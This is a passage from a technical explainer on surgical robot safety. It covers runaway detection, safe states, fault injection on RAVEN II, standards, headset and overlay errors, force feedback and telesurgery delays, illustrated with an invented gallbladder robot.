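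The software needs to check how the motors actually move. The patent *System and method of automatic detection and prevention of motor runaway*, which covers a robot for heart catheters, gives four signs of trouble: a motor turns the wrong way, misses its target by more than a set amount, goes too fast or accelerates too hard. It proposes cutting the power to the motors in response.

**Watchdog timers.** A watchdog is a timer that stops the robot unless a signal keeps arriving to show that the software is running. RAVEN II's software sends this signal to a separate safety controller, which applies the brakes if the signal stops. The software also stops sending the signal when it detects too large a motor current. A watchdog detects a program that has crashed, but not one that keeps running and calculates the wrong answer.

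A da Vinci holds its instruments still unless a sensor at the viewer detects the surgeon's head. Intuitive has not published how the software handles that signal. Detecting the head does not guarantee that the surgeon can see. BEUDAMED, a database of device recalls, lists one from December 2025 for a robotic system whose viewer had outdated firmware. The surgeon could lose the picture in one eye, and with it depth perception, or in both eyes, while the robot registered no fault and the instruments stayed active. The gallbladder robot's rule that instruments move only while the headset displays the live operating field would cover this failure, provided the software checks the display itself and not just the signal going to it.

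The clutch pedal, which disconnects the hand controls, is most dangerous when the surgeon releases it. If the surgeon has moved a hand back 150 mm while the controls were disconnected, and the software still measures from the old hand position, the instrument will jump 50 mm at a scale of one third. The software has to start again from the new position and reject the first command if it would move the instrument more than a tiny distance.

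**Instrument checks.** On the da Vinci SP, a short circuit in an instrument that cuts or seals with electric current stops the current, according to an Intuitive manual. Messages appear and tones sound at both the viewer and the bedside. Checks can also fail. After screws in some da Vinci arms failed, Intuitive introduced a test in 2022 to help its technicians find the affected parts. It later discovered that the test did not alert them to whether an arm had passed or failed, according to an FDA recall notice.

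**Backup power.** If somebody unplugs a da Vinci Si's patient cart, a battery keeps basic functions running. Intuitive Surgical's *da Vinci Si* (2014), a draft manual for that older model, states that the battery is meant for safely removing the equipment from the patient, not for finishing the operation.

### How quickly the robot has to react

Suppose a fault drives an instrument at 100 mm a second (an invented figure), so the tip moves 1 mm every 10 milliseconds. The 2 mm limit has to cover the distance the tip travels while the system detects the fault, cuts the power and brakes the arm.

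Say the brakes slow the tip at 10 metres per second squared. The braking distance is

v² / 2a = 0.1² / (2 × 10) = 0.0005 m, or 0.5 mm

At full speed, the remaining 1.5 mm takes 15 milliseconds to cover. If the relay takes 5 milliseconds to cut the power, the software has 10 milliseconds to detect the fault, or ten cycles of a one-millisecond loop.

Ten cycles give the software time to wait for three bad readings in a row, so one noisy reading won't stop the operation. A watchdog that waits 50 milliseconds would let the tip travel 5 mm before responding. A surgeon takes at least a fifth of a second to react to something unexpected, and in that time the tip would travel 20 mm.

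The small safety case for taking off the headset allowed the arms 0.1 seconds to stop because it assumed a top speed of 20 mm a second. At the runaway speed, the tip would travel 10 mm in that time. The maker therefore needs a separate, much faster stop for runaway motors, with its own evidence.

Hourtash separates fast faults, which the robot has to handle within about one cycle, from slow faults, which develop over several seconds or longer. An error in gravity compensation, the force that holds up the arm's own weight, is a slow fault. It makes the arm sag a little, and a person often has to judge whether the sag matters.

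### Why the safe state cannot be "off"

For a fast fault, Hourtash describes a safe state, the condition a device enters so that a fault does not injure the patient. A hardware relay disconnects the motors from their power supply. The circuit also connects each motor's terminals together, so the motor resists being turned. Brakes hold the joints.

That stops the arms, but the patient still has instruments inside. One may be clamping an artery. If its jaws open when the power goes, the artery bleeds. If they lock shut and nobody can open them, the team cannot take the instrument out without tearing tissue. The maker has to choose a safe state for each part of the robot, and for the gallbladder robot the choices might be these:

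| Part | After a fault | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | Brakes hold them still | A tip may be touching a blood vessel |
| Jaws | Stay closed until somebody opens them by hand | They may be clamping an artery |
| Electrosurgical current | Off | It burns whatever the tip touches |
| Camera and light | On | The team has to see the instruments to remove them |

Only the current can simply be switched off. Holding the arms in place is also risky, because a patient who coughs or slides on the table will move against a rigid instrument.

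When somebody presses the emergency stop button on the da Vinci Si, the instruments and endoscope stay where they are and closed jaws remain closed, but the manual warns that their grip may weaken. A surgeon relying on those jaws to control bleeding needs an assistant ready with another clamp.

The emergency stop causes a recoverable fault, which a team member can clear on a touchscreen before the operation continues. After a non-recoverable fault, the team must take out every instrument, though the endoscope can stay, and then restart the whole system. The surgeon's viewer and the bedside touchscreen go blank during the restart. According to the manual, if the team cannot safely remove an instrument, they should watch its arm closely in case it moves.

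To convert to open surgery, the team first opens any closed instrument jaws, preferably from the console and otherwise with a manual release. If the robot is still working, they must press the emergency stop before using the release, or the instrument may move unexpectedly. They then remove the instruments and endoscope, disconnect the arms from the tubes in the body wall and move the arms away. If all power is lost, staff can push the arms aside by force.

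Rescue equipment needs the same scrutiny as the robot. In a 2014 recall, Intuitive removed the emergency grip release wrench from its release kits and revised several manuals, according to RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-1964-2014*.

Stopping the robot safely can still harm the patient. Intuitive warns in its *Important safety information* that converting an operation can mean more time under anaesthesia and more complications. Alemzadeh and colleagues examined FDA reports from 2000 to 2013 of 536 system errors that teams had detected during operations. In 488 of them the team restarted the robot, converted the operation or postponed it. Conversion was the most common, at 61.5% of the 488, and some teams restarted several times before they gave up. A check that stops the robot unnecessarily therefore adds a risk that belongs in the hazard analysis.

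### What happened when researchers broke RAVEN II on purpose

Engineers can test whether such checks work by fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt a value in the software and record what the robot does. Alemzadeh and colleagues did this to RAVEN II, guided by their STPA results.

Researchers simulated 45 fault scenarios at 25 places in the software while the robot replayed a recorded surgical movement. The faults included impossible hand positions, a pedal signal stuck on or off, false motor speeds, and wrong messages between the software, the safety controller and the motors. The researchers had to build most of these faults into the code in advance, because pausing the running program to change a value caused a delay that by itself broke the one-millisecond deadline and made the instruments shake.

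The researchers ran 2,146 experiments, but the total can't be read as a pass rate because most of the faults either had no visible effect or hung the robot before it logged the result. The findings come mainly from 368 injections in selected scenarios, which the researchers repeated and recorded by hand.

Of 23 scenarios that corrupted console inputs or control calculations, nine ended with the current check stopping the robot, four left it hanging harmlessly, three had no effect, and six caused unintended movement, a collision or broken cables. The paper does not account for the remaining scenario. In one scenario, the researchers set the motor commands to a constant value, and both arms jumped so hard that their cables snapped. Each broken cable took almost an hour to repair, so the researchers ran the most destructive tests only a few times.

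Communication faults were worse. In 17 scenarios, which made up most of the hazards that the checks missed, RAVEN II would not start, stopped moving or ignored the console. One scenario shows how two safeguards can combine to do harm. The researchers fed the software a false message that the safety controller had made an emergency stop. The software then withheld its watchdog signal, which caused the safety controller to make a real emergency stop. Restarting the robot clears a temporary fault of this kind, but if the fault is permanent, such as a loose cable, the robot stops again after every restart.

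Another failure happened during homing, the start-up routine that moves the arms into position. A false speed reading made an instrument overshoot and hit the floor of the work area. Because of this hazard, da Vinci Si users are instructed to remove the instruments before a restart.

The researchers traced the failures to four gaps. Nothing monitored the homing routine or the circuit boards that link the software to the motors, no hardware checked for unsafe motor commands, and the safety controller received no feedback from the motors or the brakes. RAVEN II's original specification called for that feedback, but the finished robot lacked it. ISO 14971's check on the finished device should catch such an omission.

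The 2015 study recommended repairs but did not make them, and the group added a new check a year later. *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied commands corrupted by an attacker, although a hardware fault could corrupt them in the same way. RAVEN II checks each motor command in software before sending it to a circuit board, so an error that enters after the check reaches the motors unchecked. The new check uses a model of the arm to predict where each command would move it, and blocks the command if the prediction looks unsafe. The calculation takes about 0.01 milliseconds, well within the one-millisecond cycle.

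The researchers compared it with RAVEN II's own checks in more than 3,000 runs, mostly in simulation:

| Corrupted signal | Check | Harmful runs detected | Harmless runs that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's commands | RAVEN II's own | 53% | 8% |
| Surgeon's commands | Model | 90% | 12% |
| Motor commands | RAVEN II's own | 81% | 5% |
| Motor commands | Model | 99.8% | 12% |

The model caught far more faults than RAVEN II's own checks, which often reacted only after the arm had moved, and it caught them before any movement. It also raised more false alarms. Its thresholds came from fault-free runs of only two recorded movements, and surgeons make many others. The test runs all simulated corrupted signals, so they do not show how often the model would interrupt ordinary surgery.

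On surgeons' advice, the group defined an unsafe jump as more than 1 mm within one or two milliseconds. The gallbladder robot's runaway instrument, at 100 mm a second, moves only 0.2 mm in two milliseconds, so it would not count. The maker can use the method but has to set its own threshold. The model also covers only the three joints that position the instrument, so it would not detect jaws that opened by themselves. A later study, *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020), altered the jaw angle in a RAVEN II simulator.

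### How small an error a check can see

A check that reacts to smaller errors will also react to more harmless ones. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* by adding artificial errors to recordings from a real RAVEN II. Their software scored how suspicious each 0.227-second stretch of data was. They counted an error as detectable if the altered stretch scored higher than a normal one nine times out of ten.

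By that measure, the software could detect a sudden false jump as small as 0.14 mm in the reported position of the tip. When the researchers spread the error over the whole stretch of data, it had to reach 1.3 mm before the software could detect it, which is more than the 1 mm they took as the limit for safe surgery.

Scoring higher nine times out of ten is far from enough for a usable alarm. The software makes about 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false alarm in one decision out of 1,000 would interrupt the surgeon about 16 times an hour. To limit false alarms to one in 100 hours, the software could raise one only about once in 1.6 million decisions. When the researchers set a fixed limit on false alarms, the software could not reliably detect any of the three error patterns they applied to the reported positions.

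How far the tip strays before an error is detected also depends on the type of error. Comparing the position the software requested with the position the arm reported revealed a corrupted motor command once the tip was 0.53 mm off. A corrupted position command went undetected until the tip was 2.85 mm off, because the arm followed the wrong command and the two positions agreed. A more accurate arm would make such an error harder to detect with this comparison.

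The fast check cannot detect cable stretch. In six hours under a load of 500 g, one joint's reported angle drifted 0.8 degrees from its true angle, and the drift in any 0.227 seconds was thousands of times smaller than the normal noise. Zhang and colleagues could track the drift only with a second check, run about once an hour with an external sensor. In ordinary surgery the surgeon corrects such a drift by eye. But if the gallbladder robot's software used the joint angles to place the bile duct mark, the mark would drift with them.

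### What the standards require

IEC 80601-2-77 is the international safety standard for surgical robots. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in July 2019, has since marked it for revision, and issued an amendment in November 2023. It adds to IEC 60601-1, the general standard for electrical medical equipment. *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019), by the draft's project leader, explains the draft. The maker has to show that no unacceptable risk arises if either the robot's control of its instruments or the information the surgeon needs degrades. For the gallbladder robot, that information includes the headset's picture.

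Other rules deal with the crowded operating room. Because the surgeon cannot see the arms outside the patient, the standard lets an assistant or a nurse watch them and react. The maker must consider whether electrosurgical equipment could interfere with the robot's controls or leak current into its instruments, and whether the sterile drapes could make the arms overheat. The maker must also test how firmly the instruments attach. One annex covers the ways a robot can stop, and another gives equations for stopping distances like the one calculated above.

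According to Chinzei, the standard contains no test methods for accuracy and no specific requirements for image guidance or for robots with some autonomy. A robot could therefore pass even if nobody has tested the claim that its instruments follow the surgeon's hands to within 1 mm, and the standard has no specific requirements for the bile duct overlay. According to the European edition from the Slovenian standards body SIST (2021), if a robot meets the minimum requirements, its remaining risks are presumed acceptable unless objective evidence shows otherwise. A fault-injection result like the snapped cables on RAVEN II would be that kind of evidence.

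IEC 62304 sets out how a maker should plan, specify, design, test, release and maintain the software, and how to handle bugs. The maker puts software in class A if a failure could not injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury and class C if it could cause a serious injury or death. When choosing the class, the maker must assume that the software will fail. The program that drives the gallbladder robot's arms would be class C, which requires the most documentation. Software from other companies, such as the headset's operating system, needs its own entry that lists its known bugs.

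A second edition of IEC 62304 would replace the three classes with two levels, as NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes. The new edition was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026).

IEC 62304 regulates how people make software but sets no limit on how often the software may fail. The 2015 edition also excludes validation, which means showing that the finished device meets its users' needs. Software that lets the robot's arms move whenever the headset detects a face could pass every test the standard calls for, even though the surgeon may be looking at the anaesthetist.

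## Testing what the surgeon sees and feels

The surgeon steers the robot using a picture, so errors in the picture cause errors in movement. On the gallbladder robot, the camera's lenses or the headset can distort the picture even when the software works correctly.

### Viewer, glasses or headset

Most da Vinci surgeons look into a closed viewer with their forehead resting against it. Wong and Crowe (2023), in *Visualisation ergonomics and robotic surgery*, credit this design with a steady view and good depth perception, even near the edges of the picture. However, the surgeon cannot see the room while looking into the viewer.

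On an open console, such as Hugo's or Versius's, the surgeon watches a screen through polarised glasses that pass a different image to each eye, and can look past the screen at the team and the arms. According to Wong and Crowe, the glasses dim the picture and weaken the sense of depth, and surgeons may tire sooner. However, they knew of no direct comparison between open and closed consoles. Hugo also tracks the surgeon and can lock its arms based on what it detects. Wong and Crowe describe head tracking, while *Utility guideline and considerations for the novel Hugo™ RAS (robotic-assisted surgery) system* describes eye tracking. The difference matters because a head tracker would miss a glance at the assistant if the surgeon's head didn't turn.

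A headset puts a small screen in front of each eye and can show the operating field at any size and position. *First use of augmented reality headset in minimally invasive general surgery* (Broderick, Spurzem and colleagues, 2025) describes 41 operations, eight of them gallbladder removals, in which seven surgeons and trainees used an Apple Vision Pro as their main screen. They could see the room through the headset's cameras and put the patient's vital signs beside the operating field.

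No patient had a complication within 30 days, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, and the study had no comparison group. The surgeons noticed no delay, but the paper reports no measurement of it. The headset weighs about 600 g, and operations of around two hours needed a fresh battery or a charger. The ordinary monitors stayed on for the rest of the team, so a surgeon whose headset failed could have looked up at one. The gallbladder robot would need a spare screen at the console for the same reason.

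None of the three displays shows anything outside the camera's frame. An instrument holding back the liver can slip out of the frame and press on the liver unseen.

### How a picture goes wrong

If the picture goes black, the surgeon knows to stop. A frozen picture is worse, because it looks as if the instrument isn't responding, and the natural reaction is to push further. At the gallbladder robot's top speed of 20 mm a second, a surgeon who takes half a second to realise that the picture has frozen could move the tip 10 mm.

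The left and right images can also fall out of step. Suppose the camera takes 60 frames a second and the left image runs one frame late. An instrument moving sideways at 20 mm a second travels 0.33 mm in that time, so the left eye sees it 0.33 mm from where the right eye does. That sounds harmless, but the brain works out depth from the small differences between the two images, and the error grows:

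depth error ≈ sideways error × distance from the lenses ÷ distance between the lenses

If the lenses are 5 mm apart and the instrument is 80 mm away, the multiplier is 16, and the instrument appears about 5 mm too near or too far. Shadows and the sizes of familiar objects would correct some of this error.

Resolution limits depth in the same way. If a picture 1,920 pixels wide shows 112 mm of tissue, one pixel covers about 0.06 mm sideways but nearly 1 mm in depth. A headset that displays the same picture only 1,200 pixels wide raises the depth per pixel to about 1.5 mm, however good the camera is.

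Colour errors are harder to notice. A display with too much red in it, for example, would hide the paleness of overstretched tissue.

Some surgeons cannot use the depth at all. Wong and Crowe cite a study of 66 surgeons in which 2% to 14%, depending on the test, had reduced or no stereo vision. No display can give these surgeons true depth, so the maker's training should include a stereo vision test.

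When people look at something close, their eyes turn inwards and their lenses focus nearer, and the two adjustments are linked. A stereo display can cause eye strain because the eyes turn to suit the apparent depth but have to keep focusing at the fixed distance of the screen. Wong and Crowe consider this mismatch much larger in a closed viewer than on an open console's screen half a metre away. A common remedy for eye strain is to look at something 20 feet away for 20 seconds every 20 minutes. A surgeon using the gallbladder robot would have to take the headset off to do this, because the headset's view of the room appears on the same screens at the same focusing distance.

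Nausea comes largely from a conflict between the eyes and the inner ear. A viewing device with a headrest mostly avoids this because the surgeon's head hardly moves. If a headset's picture is meant to stay fixed in the room, the software has to redraw it whenever the head turns. If the head turns at 50 degrees a second and redrawing takes 20 milliseconds, the picture shifts one degree from its intended position.

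The maker could lock the picture to the head instead, but then a surgeon who tilts their head also tilts the picture relative to their hands. In an experiment that Wong and Crowe cite, 45 novices moving pegs dropped more of them and took longer when the directions of hand and picture were misaligned around one axis. Broderick and colleagues asked their surgeons about workload after each operation and got low scores, but none of the questionnaire's six scales covers nausea or eye strain.

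### An error budget for the bile duct mark

An overlay can mislead even on a perfect display. Suppose the gallbladder robot's AI function recognises the bile duct while it is in plain view, and the software then keeps the mark in place as the camera moves and fat or blood covers the duct. Mistakes in recognising the duct are a matter for the AI function's own tests. The remaining registration error, the distance between the mark and the duct, has three sources, with invented typical sizes:

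- Tracking, 1 mm: the joint angles of the camera arm do not give the camera's exact position.
- Calibration, 2 mm: the software's model of the lenses differs slightly from the real lenses.
- Tissue shift, 3 mm: the duct has moved since the camera last saw it.

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1² + 2² + 3²) = √14 ≈ 3.7 mm

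A normal main bile duct is about 6 mm wide, so a mark on its centre line can be 3 mm out before it leaves the duct. The maker's limit is also 3 mm. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction across the picture, the chance that the mark is more than r millimetres out is exp(−r²/14), so this overlay would exceed the limit 53% of the time.

To stay within 3 mm 95% of the time, the combined error can be at most about 1.7 mm. Tracking and calibration alone contribute 2.2 mm, so the overlay would fail even if the tissue never moved. The errors from tracking, calibration and tissue movement would each have to fall to about 1 mm, or the software would have to remove the mark when its position became too uncertain.

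The errors may not be independent, either. A breath lifts the liver and can also tilt the camera's tube in the body wall. If tracking error and tissue shift always rise together in the same direction, they add up to 4 mm, and the total becomes 4.5 mm. *Enhanced Surgeons*, a paper on overlays for keyhole surgery, reports that researchers in several studies have also called depth a significant challenge. By the same geometry as before, if the software draws a mark a third of a millimetre out of place in one eye's image, the mark appears to float about 5 mm above or below the duct.

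### Headsets and overlays in patients

Real systems have had smaller errors than this invented budget, mostly in easier parts of the body. *Augmented Reality in Navigated Surgery* (Nicolai, Tabernée Heijtmeijer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies in which surgeons used headsets to navigate during operations. In the 27 that measured position, the average error was 2.58 mm and the range was 0.8 to 13.0 mm. Most of the 61 concerned the jaw, the brain, the spine or the joints, where bone gives the software something rigid to align with. The review excluded laparoscopic and robotic surgery, so a headset's error on a bile duct would probably be larger than 2.58 mm.

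Fifteen of the studies set a target for acceptable accuracy, and all fifteen met it. The technology may be ready for those uses, or researchers may have chosen lenient targets and not published their failures. Nicolai and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for 51 of the 61 studies. Only two were randomised trials, with 10 and 150 patients.

Other small trials point to savings in time. In a randomised trial of 40 patients listed in *Augmented Reality in Interventional Radiology*, injecting cement into a broken vertebra took 25 minutes with a HoloLens headset instead of 45, and needed less than half the X-ray time. In gallbladder surgery, surgeons have tried a headset that draws a pointer on the laparoscopic screen so that one surgeon can show another where to look. *Telestration with augmented reality in minimally invasive and robotic-assisted surgery* describes its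 use in 32 operations, in which subjective ratings of performance improved. Trials of this size are far too small to detect a change in bile duct injuries.

### What surgeons miss

An overlay mark in exactly the right place can still do harm if it draws the surgeon's attention away from everything else. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible but unexpected. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, found four experiments on it that used surgical overlays.

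In 2013 Dixon and colleagues asked 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope to a target in a model cadaver. Fifteen saw the outlines of arteries and nerves drawn over the picture, and 17 had the plain view. The researchers had left a screw in the model and draped the optic nerve into the sinus, where a surgeon could injure it. Twelve of the 17 participants with the plain view noticed the screw, the nerve or both, compared with one of the 15 with the overlay, who noticed only the screw. If the overlay had no effect, chance would produce a gap that wide about three times in 10,000. The overlay group also steered more accurately, so a test that measured only accuracy would have favoured the overlay.

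The other three experiments complicate the result:

| Participants and task | Unexpected object | Noticed without an overlay | Noticed with an overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 surgeons and trainees steering an endoscope | Screw | 15 of 25, with the same guidance on a second screen | 8 of 25 |
| 50 medical students and junior doctors finding a bulging artery in a model head | Surgical clip | 9 of 10, with no guidance | 10 of 30, over three styles of overlay |
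| 73 surgeons and trainees watching a video | Swab at the edge of the picture | 7 of 24 | 12 of 49, over two styles of overlay |

In the endoscope experiment, moving the guidance to a second screen helped people notice the screw, but only one of the 50 noticed the misplaced nerve, and that person was using the overlay. In the model head experiment, another ten people saw the guidance on a separate screen, and only four noticed the clip, no better than with two of the overlays. This suggests the guidance itself was taking up people's attention, wherever it appeared.

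The video experiment found no effect of the overlay, but busier people noticed less. Only 3 of the 39 participants who had to count instrument movements noticed the swab, against 16 of the 34 who just watched. A surgeon removing an inflamed gallbladder is at least as busy as somebody counting movements. The researchers argued that overlays had done harm in the earlier studies because the participants also had to keep a tracked probe in a camera's line of sight.

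Hults and colleagues have doubts about the methods. Three of the experiments hid two objects, and a participant who notices one may start looking for others. In Dixon's 2013 study, only four of the 32 participants reported anything unusual before the researchers asked about specific findings, and the paper does not state which question's answers were counted.

But taking guidance off the picture can distract the surgeon. *Augmented reality for minimally invasive spinal surgery* reports that surgeons who navigate by a separate screen have to keep shifting attention to it. It also reports that distraction lengthened simulated laparoscopic tasks by 30 to 40%. *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* suggests placing the guidance close to the surgical view but not on top of it.

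The maker of the gallbladder robot could find out whether its device's mark makes surgeons less likely to notice something unexpected. Surgeons would remove a gallbladder from a realistic model, half of them with the mark and half without. Each model would contain one surprise, such as a small bleed near the edge of the picture, and afterwards the researchers would ask everyone the same question, fixed in advance. If 70% of surgeons notice the bleed without the mark, the study would need about 42 surgeons in each group to show that the mark reduces this to 40%. Each surgeon could take part only once, because a surgeon who knows there is a surprise will look for it. The total of 84 surgeons is more than took part in any of the four experiments.

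### What the surgeon feels

Wong and Crowe describe a test in which 25 surgeons had to locate a metal clip in a membrane by sight alone. Experts chose the correct quarter of the membrane 67% of the time and the others 37%, when guessing would give 25%. Judging by sight works best while the tissue is moving. A steady pull is harder to judge by eye, and a pull outside the camera's view is impossible to judge by eye.

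The da Vinci 5's force-sensing instruments measure pushes and pulls but not how hard the jaws grip. The surgeon can set the feedback to low, medium or high. In a laboratory study of 28 surgeons working on models and animal tissue, the high setting reduced the maximum force by 36% when they held tissue back, 41% when they dissected and 55% when they stitched.

In *Force in robotic thoracic surgery*, Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in the robots' logs from 444 chest operations by 73 surgeons. The median force was 1.79 newtons with feedback off, 1.67 on low, 1.45 on medium and 1.32 on high. A newton is about the weight of a small apple. The surgeons chose the settings themselves, so some of the difference may come from differences between surgeons or between parts of an operation. The study did not include patient outcomes, and some of the researchers work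 for Intuitive.

It is easy to read too much into such logs, as a smaller study shows. *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology in robotic rectal surgery* (Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama, 2026) covers 13 operations by one surgeon. For the forceps that held tissue still, the average force fell from 3.07 newtons with feedback off to 2.03 on medium, and the typical peak fell from 45 newtons to 12. But the "off" figures come from the surgeon's first three operations with the new robot. The forceps also spent about 6,200 seconds per operation on "off" and only 2,100 on "medium", and a shorter recording is less likely to include a high peak. The surgeon avoided the high setting because its resistance felt strong enough to hinder smooth pulling.

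The two studies also give conflicting accounts of what the instruments can measure. Kneuertz and colleagues say the system does not quantify forces above 6.5 newtons, but Nishi and colleagues report peaks several times higher from its logs. Before a maker uses such logs as evidence, it should load the instrument with known weights and check what the log records.

Lower force is also a poor measure of safety. The FDA's summary for the da Vinci 5, reproduced on Innolitics' *da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000, da Vinci Insufflator and Tube Set* (2024), describes a study of 53 patients. Of the 21 who had gynaecological operations, two had to return to hospital and one needed another operation. More patients returned because of vaginal bleeding than after the same surgeons' earlier robotic operations. This led to the rule against using the force-sensing needle driver in hysterectomy and myomectomy,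 which Intuitive still lists in its safety information.

Two patients out of 21 is weak evidence, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. The summary gives no cause. One possibility is that surgeons who felt the thread pull back tied looser stitches. In *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*, Servais, Rashidi and colleagues (2024) randomised 29 novices to stitch pig tissue with or without the feedback, and the feedback helped. But a bench test on pig tissue cannot show whether a patient will bleed a week after surgery. Intuitive's bench, animal and simulated-use tests had not led to the restriction.

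In July 2025 the FDA cleared an on-screen gauge that displays the same forces visually. According to Innolitics' *Da Vinci Surgical System (IS5000)* (2025), the evidence was software testing and an analysis of how surgeons might misuse the gauge, with no new clinical study. The gauge gives surgeons one more thing to look at, so the attention experiments are relevant to it too.

### A test plan for the headset

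The maker can now write down what the headset has to achieve. The limits are invented.

| Property | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Point the endoscope at a flashing light and time each flash with a light sensor at the headset's screen | 0.1 seconds for 99.9% of flashes, with the computer fully loaded |
| Timing of the two eyes | The same, with a sensor at each eye | 2 milliseconds apart |
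| Resolution | Surgeons read fine line patterns 80 mm from the lenses, in clear air and in smoke | Lines 0.1 mm wide |
| Depth | Surgeons touch the tops of pegs of different heights | Within 1 mm |
| Colour | Surgeons sort images of healthy and blood-starved tissue | As accurate as on a reference monitor |
| Failure | Engineers freeze, blank or delay either eye's image, pull out the cable and drain the battery | Instruments stop within 2 mm and the whole team gets a warning |
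| Long sessions | Surgeons operate on models for three hours | Accuracy holds, and eye strain and nausea are no worse than with a closed viewer |

The delay limit applies to the slowest flashes because an average would hide an occasional long pause. By the rule of three, 3,000 flashes without a late one would support the 99.9% figure. At one flash a second, that test takes 50 minutes. The limit covers only the path from the camera to the eye. The tremor filter and the motors add more delay, as does the network in remote use.

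For the failure tests, the robot needs a way to detect a frozen picture. The software could number each frame, draw the number as a pattern of light and dark squares in a corner of the screen, and read it back with a sensor inside the headset. If the number stays the same for three frames, or 50 milliseconds, the arms have another 50 milliseconds to stop before a tip at top speed has moved 2 mm. A wireless headset that often drops several frames in a row would repeatedly interrupt the operation, so the maker has to measure how often frames are dropped, and how many in a row, before setting the threshold.

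Three hours is much longer than one gallbladder removal, which took about 50 minutes in Broderick's series, but surgeons often do several in a day. Besides using questionnaires, the maker can measure the fastest flicker a surgeon can see, which Wong and Crowe list among the objective signs of eye strain. A one-day test cannot detect harm that develops slowly. Wong and Crowe cite a survey of 432 robotic surgeons in which eye symptoms were more common among those who had practised robotic surgery for longer.

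### What the FDA publishes, and what is missing

The FDA keeps a public list of devices that use augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to a view of the real world, or virtual reality, which replaces that view. The list had 104 entries in December 2025, up from 39 three years earlier, according to the consultancy Exponent (2026). The agency identifies the devices largely from terms in its public decision summaries and notes that the list is incomplete. Makers will find it a good place to look for precedents.

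The FDA's web page about these devices lists distraction in the operating room as a risk. The agency's leaflet for clinicians, *Augmented Reality & Virtual Reality in Medical Devices*, suggests questions to consider before using one, such as whether there is clinical evidence for it, and describes the data on long-term effects as still evolving. The agency has also held a workshop, *Medical Extended Reality*, to discuss how to evaluate such devices and identify critical gaps.

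A list and a set of questions do not give a maker a numerical target to design to. Nicolai and colleagues found stated accuracy targets only in brain surgery, jaw and face surgery, and orthopaedics. They also found that researchers seldom measured usability with a standard tool, and proposed a minimum set of results that every study should report.

"Accuracy" is ambiguous without an agreed measure. The invented bile duct mark, which has a combined error of 3.7 mm, is within 3.1 mm of the duct's centre line half the time and within 6.5 mm of it 95% of the time. Two makers selling identical overlays could therefore truthfully advertise accuracies of 3.1 mm and 6.5 mm.

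## Operating from another place

The headset tests assume that the console is in the same room as the patient. With the gallbladder robot's remote option, up to 50 km of network can separate the console from the patient. This is telesurgery, or surgery by remote teleoperation. Commands and pictures arrive after a varying delay, and some data is lost. The operation also needs a second team, and the surgeon and the patient may be under different laws.

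### Where the delay comes from

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so every 100 km between surgeon and patient adds about 1 millisecond to the round trip. The gallbladder robot's 50 km adds half a millisecond. The delay is much longer across an ocean or by satellite. A signal relayed by a satellite 36,000 km up must climb and descend twice per round trip, which takes nearly half a second. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes a Canadian experiment in which the round trip took 64 milliseconds by wire and 580 by satellite.

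On a short link, nearly all the delay comes from equipment. The figures below for the gallbladder robot are invented, except for the time to compress and unpack the video. That figure, about 50 milliseconds, comes from *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues, 2022).

| Source of delay | Same room (ms) | 50 km away (ms) |
|---|---|---|
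| Tremor filter | 27 | 27 |
| Motors and arm | 30 | 30 |
| Camera, computer and headset | 70 | 70 |
| Compressing and unpacking the video | 0 | 50 |
| Network, out and back | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 182 |

If the surgeon's hand moves at 50 mm a second and the robot scales movements down by three to one, the instrument tip moves at about 17 mm a second. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the tip travels about 3 mm, half the width of a normal main bile duct, before the surgeon sees it move. The surgeon also needs about 200 milliseconds to react to anything unexpected, so the tip travels nearly 7 mm before it stops.

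The remote picture also exceeds the headset test plan's limit of 0.1 seconds from camera to eye, which the local picture meets. Compression brings the remote delay to about 0.12 seconds. The maker could leave the picture uncompressed, but sending two images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels 60 times a second takes about 6 gigabits a second. A private fibre line can carry that over 50 km, but it would be expensive across a continent, so long-distance systems compress the picture.

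A reported "latency" may be any of these figures. The gallbladder robot's maker could truthfully advertise 5 milliseconds for the network, 55 for all the delay the distance adds, or 182 for the whole loop. Anyone comparing two telesurgery systems has to check which one each maker measured.

### Uneven delay and missing data

A surgeon can adapt to a constant delay by slowing down. A varying delay is harder to adapt to and also makes the instruments move unevenly.

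Suppose a burst of other traffic holds up the surgeon's commands for 30 milliseconds. The hand keeps moving, so the tip falls 0.5 mm behind. If the software closed that gap in a single one-millisecond cycle, the tip would jump at 500 mm a second. The limit of 20 mm a second prevents the jump, but the tip takes about 0.15 seconds to catch up, and the surgeon sees the instrument stick and then slide. The usual remedy is a buffer, which holds messages so that they all take as long as the slowest normally do. The instrument then moves smoothly, but with a longer delay.

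Losing a message does little harm if each one contains the hand's total movement since the surgeon last pressed the clutch pedal, because the next message makes up for the loss. If each message contained only the latest step, every loss would leave a permanent error. At 1,000 messages a second, losing one in 1,000 could put the instrument tip 1 mm out of position after a minute of steady movement in one direction.

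Missing video is worse because compressed video stores frames as changes from earlier ones, so one lost piece can spoil the picture until the next complete frame arrives.

### How much delay surgeons can work with

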